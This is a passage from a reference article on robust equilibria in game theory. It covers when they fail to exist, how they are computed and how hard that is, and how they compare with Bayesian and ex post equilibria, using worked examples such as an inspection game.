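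| Player 2's action | Player 1's payoff | Player 3's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| L | 2 + x | 2 + 2y |
| M | x | 2y |
| R | 1 − x | 1 − y |

If some types of player 2 play M and others play R, the only worst-case best responses are x = 1/2 and y = 1/3.

One type of player 2 gets 0 whatever happens. For every positive whole number n, there are four more types, all of which get 0 from L. One gets (x − 1/2)/n − 1/n² from M and −(x − 1/2)/n − 1/n² from R, and another has these two payoffs swapped. The remaining two are the same except that y − 1/3 replaces x − 1/2. As n grows, all these payoffs approach the first type's payoff of 0, so the set of types is closed.

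If x differs from 1/2 or y from 1/3, then some types with a large n play M and others play R, so players 1 and 3 want to move to x = 1/2 and y = 1/3. At those values, however, every type except the indifferent one strictly prefers L. L is never the worst case for players 1 and 3, so the indifferent type determines their worst case. Player 1 will stay at x = 1/2 only if that type plays R with probability 1/2, while player 3 will stay at y = 1/3 only if the probability is 2/3. Both conditions can't hold at once, so the game has no robust equilibrium.

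### Fearing every rational reply

The threshold game's equilibrium assumes player 1 knows that type 1/2 plays L with probability 3/4. This is a strong assumption, because that type is indifferent between its actions. A more cautious player 1 might guard against every reply that would be rational for some type. An equilibrium would then be a strategy x that is a worst-case best response to all the replies that are rational against x.

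No such x exists, even if c can take any value in the closed, convex set [1/6, 1/2].

| Player 1's x | Rational replies | Player 1's best response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | L | 1 |
| From 1/6 to 1/2 | L, R and every mix of them | 3/4 |
| Above 1/2 | R | 0 |

In the middle row, some type has c equal to x. That type could rationally do anything, so player 1 has to guard against both L and R.

The worst-case payoff is no longer continuous, because the set of rational replies shrinks from all replies to R alone as x rises past 1/2. Player 1's best response falls from 3/4 to 0 at that point. When player 1 knows the plan, type 1/2 can fill the gap between these responses by randomizing. Nishimura, Hayashi and Fukushima rule out such jumps by assuming the set of feared strategies changes gradually.

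Uncertainty about c does not cause the failure. If player 1 knew that c was 1/2 but still guarded against every rational reply, its best response would be 1 for x below 1/2, 3/4 at x = 1/2 and 0 for x above 1/2. There would be no equilibrium of this kind, although the ordinary game has a Nash equilibrium.

A player can still choose sensibly when no equilibrium exists. Under Mass's rational maximin criterion, player 1 guards against both L and R by playing A with probability 3/4, which guarantees an expected payoff of 3/4. This strategy may not be a best response to what player 2 does.

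Player 1 does better if it can commit to x in advance. Just above x = 1/2, every type replies with R, so x = 0.51, for example, guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1.47. Player 1 can bring this guarantee as close to 1.5 as it likes by lowering x towards 1/2, but at x = 1/2 type 1/2 might reply with L, which would give player 1 only 0.5. Player 1 therefore has no best strategy.

### Breaking ties by the best outcome

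Breaking ties by the best case, as MINthenMAX does, removes the only equilibrium of the threshold game. The same happens in the game that Nehama uses as a proof, where the row player gets these payoffs:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 |

The column player always gets 0 from L. From R, type 1 gets 1 if the row player plays T and −2 if it plays B, while type 2 gets 2 and −1. Type 1 is therefore willing to randomize only if the probability of T is 2/3, and type 2 only if it is 1/3.

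Without the tie-breaking rule, the game has one equilibrium, in which the row player plays T with probability 2/3, type 1 plays L half the time, and type 2 always plays R. The row player expects 0 against type 1 whatever it does, so all its strategies have a worst-case payoff of 0. But B would give it 1 against type 2, and T never gives more than 0, so under MINthenMAX the row player switches to B. The rule cannot add equilibria, so the game has none under MINthenMAX.

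Nehama points out that two of Kakutani's conditions fail, one of which is the closed graph. If type 1 plays L even slightly more than half the time, B's worst case is negative and T is the only best response. At exactly half, B is the only best response.

The other condition is convexity. Suppose a player faces three possible rivals, against whom one action yields 2, 0 and 0, and another yields 0, 2 and 0. Both actions have a worst case of 0 and a best case of 2. An even mix yields 1, 1 and 0, so its worst case is still 0 but its best case is only 1. The player is therefore willing to choose either action but not to randomize between them.

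Nehama's game has an equilibrium again if the row player gives the best case a small weight instead of using it only to break ties. For example, if the row player maximizes 90 percent of its worst-case payoff plus 10 percent of its best-case payoff, it is indifferent between T and B when type 1 plays L with probability 5/9 and type 2 plays R. It can then play T with probability 2/3, as before. This does not guarantee an equilibrium in every game, because mixing two actions can still reduce the best-case payoff.

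### One adversary for two players

The existence proof for finite games gives each player its own adversary. If there is instead a single adversary that tries to hurt one of the players, an equilibrium may not exist. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) gives an example of this, but presents it as evidence of a different problem.

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, moves between states. In each period, the players' actions determine their payoffs and the probabilities of moving to each state. In a robust Markov game, the players know only a set of possible transition probabilities. Roch and Wang look for equilibria in stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state. The players in their model care about their average payoff over an infinite future.

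In their example, two players each choose 1 or 2, and only their first choice matters. If they choose different numbers, the game moves to a bad state, where player 1 gets 0 in every period. If they both choose the reliable number, the game always moves to a good state, where player 1 gets 1 in every period. If they both choose the other number, it moves there only with probability e. Nobody knows which number is the reliable one. Player 2's payoff in each period is the negative of player 1's.

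Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose 1. The chance of reaching the good state is

pq + e(1 − p)(1 − q) if 1 is the reliable number, and epq + (1 − p)(1 − q) if 2 is.

Player 1's worst-case payoff is the smaller of these. Roch and Wang give player 2 the negative of that number, so both players share an adversary that hurts player 1 and helps player 2.

Suppose e is 1/5 and player 1 randomizes evenly. If player 2 always chooses 1, the adversary makes 1 the unreliable number, so the chance of the good state is 0.1 and player 2 gets −0.1. The same is true if player 2 always chooses 2. If player 2 randomizes evenly, the players could match on either number, and the adversary can make only one of them unreliable. The chance of the good state is then 0.3, and player 2 gets −0.3.

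Player 2's payoff is thus higher at both ends than in the middle, so it is not quasi-concave and player 2 never randomizes. If player 2 always chooses 1, player 1 does too. Player 2 then switches to 2, player 1 follows, and the cycle repeats. Player 1 can guarantee itself at most 1/10, but player 2 cannot hold player 1's payoff below 1/6. In a zero-sum game with an equilibrium, these two values would be equal.

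With separate adversaries, player 2 fears that the good state is as likely as possible, so player 2's payoff is the negative of the larger number. Randomizing evenly is now an equilibrium. Both numbers are then 0.3, and neither player gains by deviating, because changing p lowers the smaller number and changing q raises the larger one. This is an ordinary finite robust game with two possible payoff tables, so the general existence theorem applies.

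The main text of Roch and Wang's paper also defines a separate worst case for each player. They point out that a zero-sum game then stops being zero-sum, because the players' worst cases differ. The example fits neither this definition nor their assumption that the uncertainty set is rectangular, which lets the adversary choose separately for each state and each combination of actions. A rectangular adversary could make both numbers unreliable. Player 1's worst-case payoff would then be e times the chance of a match, and randomizing evenly would be an equilibrium even with a shared adversary.

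Discounting future payoffs would change every payoff in the example by the same factor, and a shared adversary would still rule out an equilibrium, so long-run averages do not cause the failure either. Yet *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control* proves that finite stochastic games with discounting have equilibria when each player guards against its own worst case.

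### When only the long run counts

Long-run averages cause trouble in other games, with or without uncertainty. Suppose a player gets 1 a day until the game ends and 0 afterwards. If the game never ends, the average is 1. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each day, it will eventually end, and the average over an infinite future is 0. A tiny change in someone's strategy can therefore move the average from 1 to 0. Discounting prevents this jump. If a player discounts each day by 1 percent, the same small risk reduces the value of the game by only about 9 percent.

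In the Big Match, a game David Gillette introduced in 1957, player 2 picks 0 or 1 each day and player 1 tries to guess the number. Player 1 scores one point for each correct guess. The first time player 1 guesses 1, that day's result repeats on every later day.

Suppose player 1 uses a stationary strategy. If it ever guesses 1, player 2 can always pick 0, and player 1 will eventually be stuck with a wrong guess. If it never guesses 1, player 2 can always pick 1. No stationary strategy therefore guarantees player 1 more than 0, while player 2 can hold it to 1/2 by tossing a coin, so there is no stationary equilibrium. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson proved in 1968 that player 1 can guarantee almost 1/2, but only by using the history of play. Since an uncertainty set can contain just one possibility, the Big Match also proves the result for which Roch and Wang constructed their example.

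Roch and Wang prove that a stationary robust equilibrium exists in irreducible games if the uncertainty set is rectangular, compact and convex. A game is irreducible if the players can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever strategies they use and whichever transition probabilities are true.

The proof holds the rivals' strategies fixed and considers one player's problem. Let g be the highest long-run average the player can guarantee, V(s) the relative advantage of starting in state s, and r(s, a) the immediate payoff from action a. These satisfy

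V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − g + min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ],

where P(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities. Roch and Wang prove that this equation has a solution, which is unique apart from a constant that one can add to V. They say that an earlier paper had given an incorrect proof that such equations can be solved. A strategy is optimal if it uses only maximizing actions in each state. Any mix of two optimal strategies does this as well, so the best responses form a convex set, and Kakutani's theorem applies.

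They also prove that an equilibrium exists under a weaker assumption. Some states may disappear from play permanently, but among the rest, each player must have some strategy that can take it from any state to any other. The equation must again have a unique solution, apart from the constant. Some best responses may not satisfy the equation under this assumption, so the proof applies Kakutani's theorem only to those that do.

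A shared adversary does not prevent a robust equilibrium from existing when all the players want the same thing. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches* (Wang, 2026) considers a population so large that no individual affects the whole. Everyone has the same payoff function and discounts future payoffs. In equilibrium, each individual's strategy maximizes their worst-case payoff, the transition probabilities are the worst ones for that strategy, and the population's distribution across states stays constant under those probabilities.

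Wang proves that such an equilibrium exists if the uncertainty sets are convex and compact and change continuously with the population's distribution. The traders' game with sun and rain needed no convexity, but its adversaries were only used to calculate guarantees. In Wang's model, the adversary's choice also determines where the population ends up.

### Equilibria for uncertain patience

Another way to deal with these failures is to require only approximate equilibria. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, does this for players whose patience is uncertain. Each player values a stream of payoffs by a weighted average whose weights never increase over time. The distance between two valuations is the largest difference between their weights in any period.

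Neyman calls a strategy profile a robust ε-equilibrium for a set of valuations if no player can gain more than ε by deviating, whichever valuations in the set are the true ones, and the players' payoffs vary by at most ε across the set. This is closer to an approximate ex post equilibrium, with the added requirement that payoffs be stable. It is not a robust equilibrium in the sense of Aghassi and Bertsimas, because the players do not maximize a worst-case payoff.

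Even a game without decisions can fail the second condition. In Neyman's example, a player receives 1 a day from day nⁿ until the day before (n + 1)ⁿ⁺¹ if n is odd, and 0 a day if n is even. The average payoff is 0.91 over the first 255 days but 0.07 over the first 3,124. The weights that these two averages give to any one day differ by less than 0.004. Similar swings continue forever while the differences in weights shrink towards zero, so no strategy can make the payoffs stable.

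Neyman proves that a stochastic game has robust ε-equilibria for every positive ε and all sufficiently small sets of valuations if and only if it has what he calls uniform approximate equilibrium payoffs. A game has such payoffs if, for any tolerance, some strategy profile is an approximate equilibrium over every long enough horizon, with nearly the same payoffs each time. A theorem that Nicolas Vieille published in 2000 implies that all two-player games with finitely many states and actions have this property. Whether all finite games with three or more players also have it is a well-known open problem. If a mediator can send the players private signals during play, every finite game has robust ε-equilibria of a corresponding kind.

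Neyman's theorem does not cover uncertain transition probabilities, which Roch and Wang study. Eilon Solan proved in 2003 that the long-run value of a finite zero-sum game changes only slightly if the transition probabilities change slightly, as long as impossible transitions stay impossible. But the strategies that achieve this value may depend on the exact probabilities. Neyman leaves open whether each player has a single strategy that is nearly optimal for all transition probabilities close enough to the estimated ones.

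## How is a robust equilibrium found, and how hard is it?

A player who knows the rivals' strategies can find a worst-case best response by solving a linear or cone program. Finding a robust equilibrium requires solving all the players' problems together, because each player's problem depends on the others' strategies, which are not yet known.

### When the worst case never changes

The equilibria of some robust games are the Nash equilibria of an ordinary game with worst-case payoffs. Aghassi and Bertsimas proved this for games in which each uncertain parameter lies in its own interval and moves all of a player's payoffs in the same direction (Theorem 4). Each player can then assume the worst value of each parameter, whatever strategies the players choose.

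In the free-rider game, two players each decide whether to contribute to a public good, and each receives a benefit of 1 if at least one contributes. They know only that contributing costs between 1/4 and 5/8. A higher cost never raises a player's payoff, so both plan for a cost of 5/8. The row player's worst-case payoff is listed first.

| | Contribute | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 3/8; 3/8 | 3/8; 1 |
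| Don't | 1; 3/8 | 0; 0 |

This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player contributes and the other doesn't. In the third, each player contributes with probability 3/8, which makes both actions worth 3/8. At least one player then contributes 61 percent of the time. If both knew that the cost was 1/4, that figure would be 94 percent.

The worst end of an interval can differ between players, as it did for the ice cream seller who feared rain and the umbrella seller who feared sun. Their robust game is still an ordinary game, with the ice cream seller's payoffs calculated for rain and the umbrella seller's for sun.

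*Studies on Second-Order Cone Complementarity Problems* (Hayashi, 2004) covers two-player games in which each entry of a player's cost table is known only to lie within its own interval. Since probabilities are never negative, the worst table is always the one with every cost at its upper limit. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can then be applied to these upper-limit tables without modification.

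### A system for all the players

The two traders who choose between ice cream and umbrellas have no fixed worst case, because sun helps one good and hurts the other. Suppose one trader brings ice cream with probability p and the rival does so with probability q. The first trader's strategy is a worst-case best response if there are a guarantee v and a weight w between 0 and 1 such that

v ≤ p(4 − 2q), v ≤ (1 − p)(1 + q), v ≥ w(4 − 2q) and v ≥ (1 − w)(1 + q).

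The first two inequalities mean that the trader expects at least v in either weather. The last two mean that no strategy can guarantee more than v, because neither good would pay more than v on average if the chance of sun were w. Four similar inequalities apply to the rival, with p and q swapped and the rival's own guarantee and weight in place of v and w. Solving all eight together gives the equilibrium found earlier, in which both traders bring ice cream with probability 2 − √3.

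The first trader's inequalities are linear when q is fixed, but when q is unknown they contain products such as pq and wq. With N players, the products can involve all N players' probabilities. The resulting system is multilinear, meaning it is linear in each group of unknowns when the others are fixed.

Aghassi and Bertsimas's Theorem 3 gives such a system for any bounded polyhedron of payoff tables. Let player i's uncertainty set contain every table a that satisfies Da ≥ d. By the same duality that solves a single player's problem, a profile is a robust equilibrium if each player has a table a, a guarantee v and a list of multipliers y ≥ 0 such that

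- Da ≥ d, so the table is possible.
- No action pays more than v under this table, given the rivals' strategies.
- Dᵀy equals the list of probabilities that the players' strategies give to the outcomes.
- d·y ≥ v.

The last two conditions prove that the player's strategy guarantees at least v, and the first two prove that no strategy guarantees more. Every robust equilibrium also has a table, guarantee and multipliers that satisfy the system.

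As in the single player's problem, there is no need to list the corners of the uncertainty set. But the payoff tables grow quickly with the number of players and actions. A game with two players and two actions each has 4 outcomes, one with five players and five actions each has 3,125, and one with ten players and five actions each has almost 10 million. A system can be much smaller if a few parameters, such as the weather, determine all the payoffs.

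To solve the system, Aghassi and Bertsimas minimized a penalty equal to the sum of the squared violations, which is zero only at a solution. For example, if the traders' probabilities and weights all start at 1/3 and both guarantees start at 1, four of the eight inequalities fail by 1/9 each, for a penalty of about 0.05. An algorithm then adjusts all the unknowns step by step to reduce the penalty. Because of the products, the penalty is not convex, and the algorithm can get stuck at a point where the penalty is still positive but every small change increases it.

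In experiments from 2006, the method took 71 iterations and half a second on an inspection game, in which an employer decides whether to check on an employee. On routing games, in which players choose paths through a network, the proportional error was about 2 in 10 million with two players and two paths. With five players and five paths, it was still 0.59 after 17.7 minutes, too large for a useful approximation. Computers are much faster now, but extra speed does not help if the algorithm has stopped making progress, and each additional player still multiplies the number of outcomes.

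### Balls and cones

If the uncertainty sets are balls, the worst-case payoffs contain square roots and the system is no longer multilinear. Hayashi, Yamashita and Fukushima instead wrote two-player robust games as complementarity problems.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium already has this form. Each action has a probability of being chosen and a shortfall, which is how far its payoff is below that of the best action. Neither can be negative, and in equilibrium at least one must be zero. In the free-rider game, if the rival doesn't contribute, not contributing has a shortfall of 3/8, so its probability must be zero. When a two-player game has no uncertainty, these conditions form a linear complementarity problem, for which algorithms have existed since the 1960s.

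When the uncertainty sets are balls, the conditions involve vectors as well as single numbers. Each vector must lie in a second-order cone, meaning that its first entry is at least as large as the length of the vector formed by the rest. In three dimensions, this set looks like an ice cream cone. Two vectors in the cone must be perpendicular, which replaces the requirement that one of two numbers be zero. Hayashi shows that this second-order cone complementarity problem covers several kinds of uncertainty.

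If a player's whole cost table could be off by an error of size ρ, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors, the player's worst-case cost is

y·Az + ρ‖y‖‖z‖,

where A is the nominal table, y and z are the two players' strategies and ‖y‖ is the length of y. The player can reduce the last term by mixing, as a trader with two markets can. The rival's mixing reduces it too, because it spreads the player's exposure over more entries of the table. If the rival moves from a single action to an even mix of four, the last term falls by half.

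The player may instead know the table but be unsure of the rival's strategy. The extra term is then ρ times the length of a vector whose entries are the differences between the player's expected cost against each of the rival's actions and the average of those costs. This term is zero if the expected cost is the same against every action, so the player favours strategies whose expected cost depends less on what the rival does.

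Hayashi's ball of possible rival strategies can include some that no rival could play. If the rival chooses the first of two actions for certain and ρ is 0.2, the ball contains a strategy with probabilities of 1.14 and −0.14. The probabilities add up to 1, but the definition allows negative ones. The player may therefore be more cautious than the uncertainty justifies.

These cone problems are small but not necessarily easy to solve. When a player is unsure of the rival's strategy, a game between two players with 100 actions each gives a problem with only 406 unknowns. Hayashi's solver, which combines Newton's method with a smoothed version of the conditions, is proven to converge rapidly only on monotone problems. The solutions of a monotone problem form a convex set, so a game with exactly three equilibria cannot give a monotone problem. Without uncertainty, a two-player game gives a monotone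 problem only if it is zero-sum or equivalent to a zero-sum game.

Nishimura and colleagues used this solver for the three-player game in which growing uncertainty reduced three robust equilibria to one. The convergence proof did not apply while there were three equilibria, which is one reason to start the solver from many random points, as they did. For the nominal game, they could find every Nash equilibrium with a branch-and-bound search, which divides up the possible strategies and rules out whole regions at a time.

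Their results also imply that uncertainty can make the search easier. In their model of quadratic costs, if the matrix of the balls' radii is positive definite, then multiplying all the radii by a large enough number makes the game strictly monotone, whatever the nominal costs. This happens because the curvature that the uncertainty adds eventually outweighs everything else, and it leaves only one equilibrium to find. Players must be unsure of the quadratic part of their own costs, so the result doesn't apply to games that consist only of payoff tables.

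Players who are unsure of both their costs and their rivals' strategies have to solve semidefinite programs, which Nishimura and colleagues combine into a semidefinite complementarity problem. For two players with 10 actions each, each player's constraint involves a 110-by-110 matrix. Hayashi advises against using the semidefinite form when a second-order cone is sufficient, because working with matrices takes much more computation.

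### Avoiding the cones

*Mixed complementarity problems for robust optimization equilibrium in bimatrix game* (Luo, 2012) replaces the balls with polyhedra. Each error has its own limits, which can differ for increases and decreases, and another limit applies to the errors combined. Luo also requires every possible rival strategy to have nonnegative probabilities, which removes the impossible strategies in Hayashi's ball. Each player's problem is then a linear program, and the equilibrium conditions form a mixed complementarity problem without cones.

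Luo argues that this makes the problem easier to solve, but it also makes the problem larger. For uncertain costs in a game with three actions per player, Luo's system has 134 unknowns, compared with 16 in Hayashi's version with a ball for each column or row. Luo does not compare running times.

The results of Luo's numerical test are also unreliable. In one reported equilibrium, the second player's cost is 28.7, although always choosing its second action would keep its worst-case cost to at most 16.3. The first player's listed strategy doesn't match the reported costs either, and if that strategy is correct, the second player should always choose its first action. The profile is therefore not an equilibrium, whether the reported costs or the listed strategy are correct. These problems don't affect the idea of using polyhedra, but the test provides little evidence of how well the method works.

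### How hard is the general problem?

Nehama proves that finding a robust equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the world has finitely many possible states (Corollary 5). PPAD is a class of problems that one can solve by following a path through a huge network from a known end to an unknown one. Each step is easy, but the path can be exponentially long. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and no known algorithm solves all such problems in reasonable time.

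Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game is also PPAD-complete. Since an ordinary game is a robust game with only one possible state, robust games are at least as hard. To show that they are no harder, Nehama uses the fixed-point proof that an equilibrium exists. The only new step is computing worst-case best responses, which a linear program with one constraint for each state does in polynomial time.

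The existence proof that adds adversaries, one for each type of each player, gives another way to see this. The proof also works for approximate equilibria. If no player or adversary in the larger game can gain more than ε by switching strategies, then no player in the robust game can raise its worst-case payoff by more than 2ε.

The larger game has many more participants, but nobody has to write out its full payoff table, because each type's payoff depends only on the state its adversary picks and on what the rivals do in that state.

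The PPAD result has to be about approximate equilibria, because the exact probabilities can be irrational, as in the traders' game. The same is true of ordinary games with three or more players. An approximate equilibrium may not be close to an exact one, even though no player can gain much by deviating from it.

Nehama also measures difficulty relative to the length of a full list of states, which may be very long. Ten players with two possible types each produce 1,024 combinations. For a polyhedron with a huge number of corners, duality still makes each player's best response easy to compute, but Nehama's corollary does not cover uncertainty sets described this way.

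### How uncertainty can make an easy game hard

Uncertainty doesn't raise the complexity class of finding an equilibrium for games in general, but it can for zero-sum games. A linear program quickly finds an equilibrium of an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. If the entries of the payoff table are uncertain, the players' worst-case payoffs no longer add to zero, so the linear program may not give an equilibrium.

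Every two-player game is the robust version of some zero-sum game. Suppose an outcome pays the row player a and the column player b. Subtracting a large enough constant from every payoff ensures that a + b is never positive, and doesn't change the equilibria. The corresponding zero-sum game pays the row player (a − b)/2, with a possible error of up to −(a + b)/2 in either direction. The row player's worst-case payoff is then a, and the column player's is b.

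The free-rider game is an example. We get it from the following zero-sum game after subtracting 1 from each worst-case payoff. Each entry lists the row player's payoff and the largest possible error.

| | Contribute | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0 ± 5/8 | −5/16 ± 5/16 |
| Don't | 5/16 ± 5/16 | 0 ± 1 |

Finding robust equilibria of zero-sum games with interval uncertainty is therefore as hard as finding Nash equilibria of general two-player games. A linear program can still find each player's strategy with the best guaranteed payoff against anything the rival might do, but these strategies may not form an equilibrium. In the free-rider game, each player's safest choice is to contribute, which guarantees a payoff of 3/8, but if both contribute, each would rather let the other contribute alone.

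## How does a robust equilibrium differ from a Bayesian or an ex post one?

No player wants to switch strategies in a Bayesian, robust or ex post equilibrium, but the criterion for choosing a strategy differs. A Bayesian player maximizes the average payoff over the uncertainty set U, weighting each utility function u by its probability π(u). A robust player maximizes the lowest payoff over U. In an ex post equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal whichever utility function in U is the true one.

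| Equilibrium | Player i's strategy x, given the rivals' strategies x₋ᵢ | Needs probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | maximizes Σ π(u)u(x, x₋ᵢ) | Yes |
| Robust | maximizes the minimum of u(x, x₋ᵢ) over u in U | No |
| Ex post | maximizes u(x, x₋ᵢ) for every u in U | No |

With finitely many players, actions and types, a Bayesian equilibrium always exists, as a robust one does, but an ex post equilibrium may not.

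### The inspection game

An employee decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. The wage is 15, but an employee caught shirking gets nothing. Working costs the employee g and produces 20 for the employer. Inspecting costs the employer h. The employee's payoff comes first.

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Shirk | 0; −h | 15; −15 |
| Work | 15 − g; 5 − h | 15 − g; 5 |

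If the employer inspects with probability y, shirking gives the employee 15(1 − y) on average and working gives 15 − g, so the employee is indifferent when y = g/15. If the employee shirks with probability x, an inspection saves the employer 15x in wages on average, so the employer is indifferent when x = h/15. When both costs are known and lie between 0 and 15, these probabilities form the only equilibrium. Neither player can settle on a single action, because the employer would inspect an employee who always shirked, the employee would then work, the employer would then stop inspecting, and the employee would go back to shirking.

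Suppose now that g lies between 8 and 12 and h between 4 and 6, and that neither player knows either cost. Payoffs are linear in the costs, so Bayesian players need only the average costs. If these are 10 and 5, the employee shirks with probability 1/3 and the employer inspects with probability 2/3. Robust players plan for costs of 12 and 6, which raises the probabilities to 2/5 and 4/5. Shirking rises because an employer who plans for a higher inspection cost needs a higher probability of shirking before an inspection seems worthwhile.

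The game has no ex post equilibrium, because no profile is an equilibrium for every possible pair of costs. If the costs are 8 and 4, the only equilibrium has probabilities of 4/15 and 8/15, and if they are 12 and 6, the only equilibrium has probabilities of 2/5 and 4/5.

### Every ex post equilibrium is robust

Suppose a profile is an ex post equilibrium, and let y be any other strategy for player i. For every u in U,

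u(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ u(y, x₋ᵢ) ≥ ρᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the worst-case payoff, as before. The left-hand side is never below ρᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ), so its lowest value, ρᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ), isn't either. No switch improves the player's guarantee, and the profile is a robust equilibrium. If players have private types, the same proof works for each type, with the rivals' possible types in place of the possible utility functions.

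An ex post equilibrium is also a Bayesian equilibrium for any probabilities over U, as averaging the first inequality over U shows. Conversely, a profile that is a Bayesian equilibrium for all such probabilities must be an ex post equilibrium, because the probabilities could put all the weight on a single u.

A robust equilibrium need not be an ex post one. In the free-rider game, where contributing costs between 1/4 and 5/8, the two robust equilibria in which exactly one player contributes are also ex post equilibria, because they remain equilibria at any cost in that range. The third, in which both players randomize, is not ex post, because it is an equilibrium only if the cost is exactly 5/8.

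In *Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Guo, Curmei and colleagues (2020) work out which payoff tables preserve a given equilibrium. The actions a player uses must remain equally good, which gives equations, and unused actions must not become better than those, which gives inequalities. Even small changes in payoffs usually break the equations, so ex post equilibria in which players randomize are rare unless the payoffs vary in a very particular way.

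Guo and colleagues also give a linear program for finding ex post equilibria in zero-sum polymatrix games. In these games, each player plays a separate two-player game against each of its neighbours in a network, using the same strategy in all of them, and everyone's payoffs add up to zero. The program minimizes the total amount that players could gain by switching strategies, summed over the payoff tables at the corners of the uncertainty set. This total is zero only in an ex post equilibrium, so if the minimum is positive, no such equilibrium exists. Their theorem states that every optimal solution is an ex post equilibrium, but the proof assumes that one exists.

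It is enough to check the corners because a strategy that is optimal under several tables is also optimal under any average of them.

### Harsanyi's common prior

Bayesian players need beliefs about costs and about each other's beliefs. The employee's choice depends on what the employer's inspection cost might be, what the employer thinks the employee's cost is, what the employer thinks the employee thinks, and so on. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III*, Harsanyi set out to avoid this endless sequence.

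Harsanyi imagined a lottery that draws every player's type before the game begins. All the players know its odds, which he called the basic probability distribution, but each sees only its own type. This turns the problem into an ordinary game with a chance move at the start.

Suppose the lottery gives a probability of 0.4 to the costs (8, 4), 0.1 to (8, 6), 0.1 to (12, 4) and 0.4 to (12, 6). An employee whose cost is 8 then thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the employer's cost is 4, while an employee whose cost is 12 thinks the chance is 20 percent. Their beliefs differ only because they have different information. The assumption that all the players' beliefs come from one distribution in this way is now called the common prior assumption.

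Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, calls a game "consistent" if it has a basic distribution and "inconsistent" if it doesn't. He shows that the distribution in a consistent game is essentially unique.

### When each side knows its own cost

Suppose the employee's cost is either 8 or 12 and the employer's is either 4 or 6. Each knows their own cost and the other's plan, but not the other's cost. The solutions below were worked out for this reference.

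In the robust game, an employee guards against the type of employer who inspects more often. Let Y be that type's probability of inspecting. An employee with cost g shirks if Y is below g/15, so the cutoff is 8/15 for an employee with cost 8 and 12/15 for one with cost 12.

If the employee shirks with probability x and the employer inspects with probability y, the employer's expected profit is

5 − 20x + y(15x − h).

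Raising the probability of shirking, x, lowers the employer's payoff at a rate of 20 − 15y, which is positive even if the employer always inspects (y = 1). The worst case for an employer is therefore the type of employee who shirks more often. If that type shirks with probability X, an employer with inspection cost h inspects when X is above h/15. The cutoffs are 4/15 for a cost of 4 and 6/15 for a cost of 6.

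These cutoffs allow only one equilibrium:

- If Y were below 12/15, the cost-12 employee would shirk for certain. Both types of employer would then inspect for certain, which would make Y equal to 1.
- If Y were above 12/15, nobody would shirk, so nobody would inspect.
- Y is therefore 12/15, or 4/5. The cost-8 employee works, and X is the cost-12 employee's probability of shirking.
- If X were above 4/15, the cost-4 employer would inspect for certain. If it were below 4/15, nobody would inspect. Neither is compatible with a Y of 4/5, so X is 4/15.
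- The cost-6 employer doesn't inspect at that level of shirking, so it is the cost-4 employer who inspects with probability 4/5.

Now suppose the players are Bayesian, each cost is equally likely, and the two costs are independent. The cutoffs are the same, but the players compare them with the average probabilities of inspecting and shirking instead of the highest ones.

If the average probability of inspection were below 4/5, the cost-12 employee would shirk for certain. The average probability of shirking would then be at least 1/2, so both types of employer would inspect for certain. If the average probability of inspection were above 4/5, nobody would shirk, so nobody would inspect. The average probability of inspection is therefore 4/5, and the cost-8 employee works.

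For the probability of inspection to average 4/5, both types of employer must inspect at least sometimes, but not both for certain. The cost-6 employer must therefore be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so the average probability of shirking is 6/15, or 2/5. Only the cost-12 employee shirks, with probability 4/5. When shirking averages 2/5, the cost-4 employer inspects for certain, so the cost-6 employer inspects with probability 3/5.

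| What players know, and how they decide | Probability of shirking | Probability of inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, Bayesian | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| No costs, robust | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| Own cost, robust | Cost 12: 4/15; cost 8: 0 | Cost 4: 4/5; cost 6: 0 |
| Own cost, Bayesian | Cost 12: 4/5; cost 8: 0 | Cost 4: 1; cost 6: 3/5 |

When each player knows its own cost, robust players shirk and inspect less than Bayesian ones, whereas they did both more when neither player knew any costs. A robust employer acts as if every employee shirked as often as the cost-12 type, so it inspects even if that type shirks only a little. A Bayesian employer expects half of all employees to be diligent, which lets the cost-12 employee shirk three times as often. Similarly, the stricter type of employer alone is enough to deter a robust employee, while a Bayesian employee is deterred only if employers inspect often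 on average.

Private information also changes which inspection cost matters. A robust employer who doesn't know its own cost plans for a cost of 6 and tolerates shirking up to 6/15. If employers know their costs, those with a cost of 4 start to inspect when shirking reaches 4/15.

If the odds really are even, everyone does at least as well in the robust equilibrium as in the Bayesian one. An employer with a cost of 4 makes 0.73 on average instead of losing 1, and one with a cost of 6 makes 2.33 instead of losing 3. An employee with a cost of 12 gets 4.6 instead of 3, and one with a cost of 8 gets 7 in both. The gains come from the employer's known caution, which reduces shirking, and from the employee's, which reduces the need for inspections. An employer who secretly became cautious while employees kept to their Bayesian plans would not get these gains.

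### Objections to the common prior

One objection to the common prior assumption is that it is inconsistent with how economists treat utility. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris asks why economists accept personal utility functions but hesitate to use truly personal probabilities. Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, on which much of the field relies, derives both separately for each individual.

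A common prior also rules out open disagreement. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A related result, the no-trade theorem, implies that two such people who don't mind risk cannot have common knowledge that both expect to gain from a bet.

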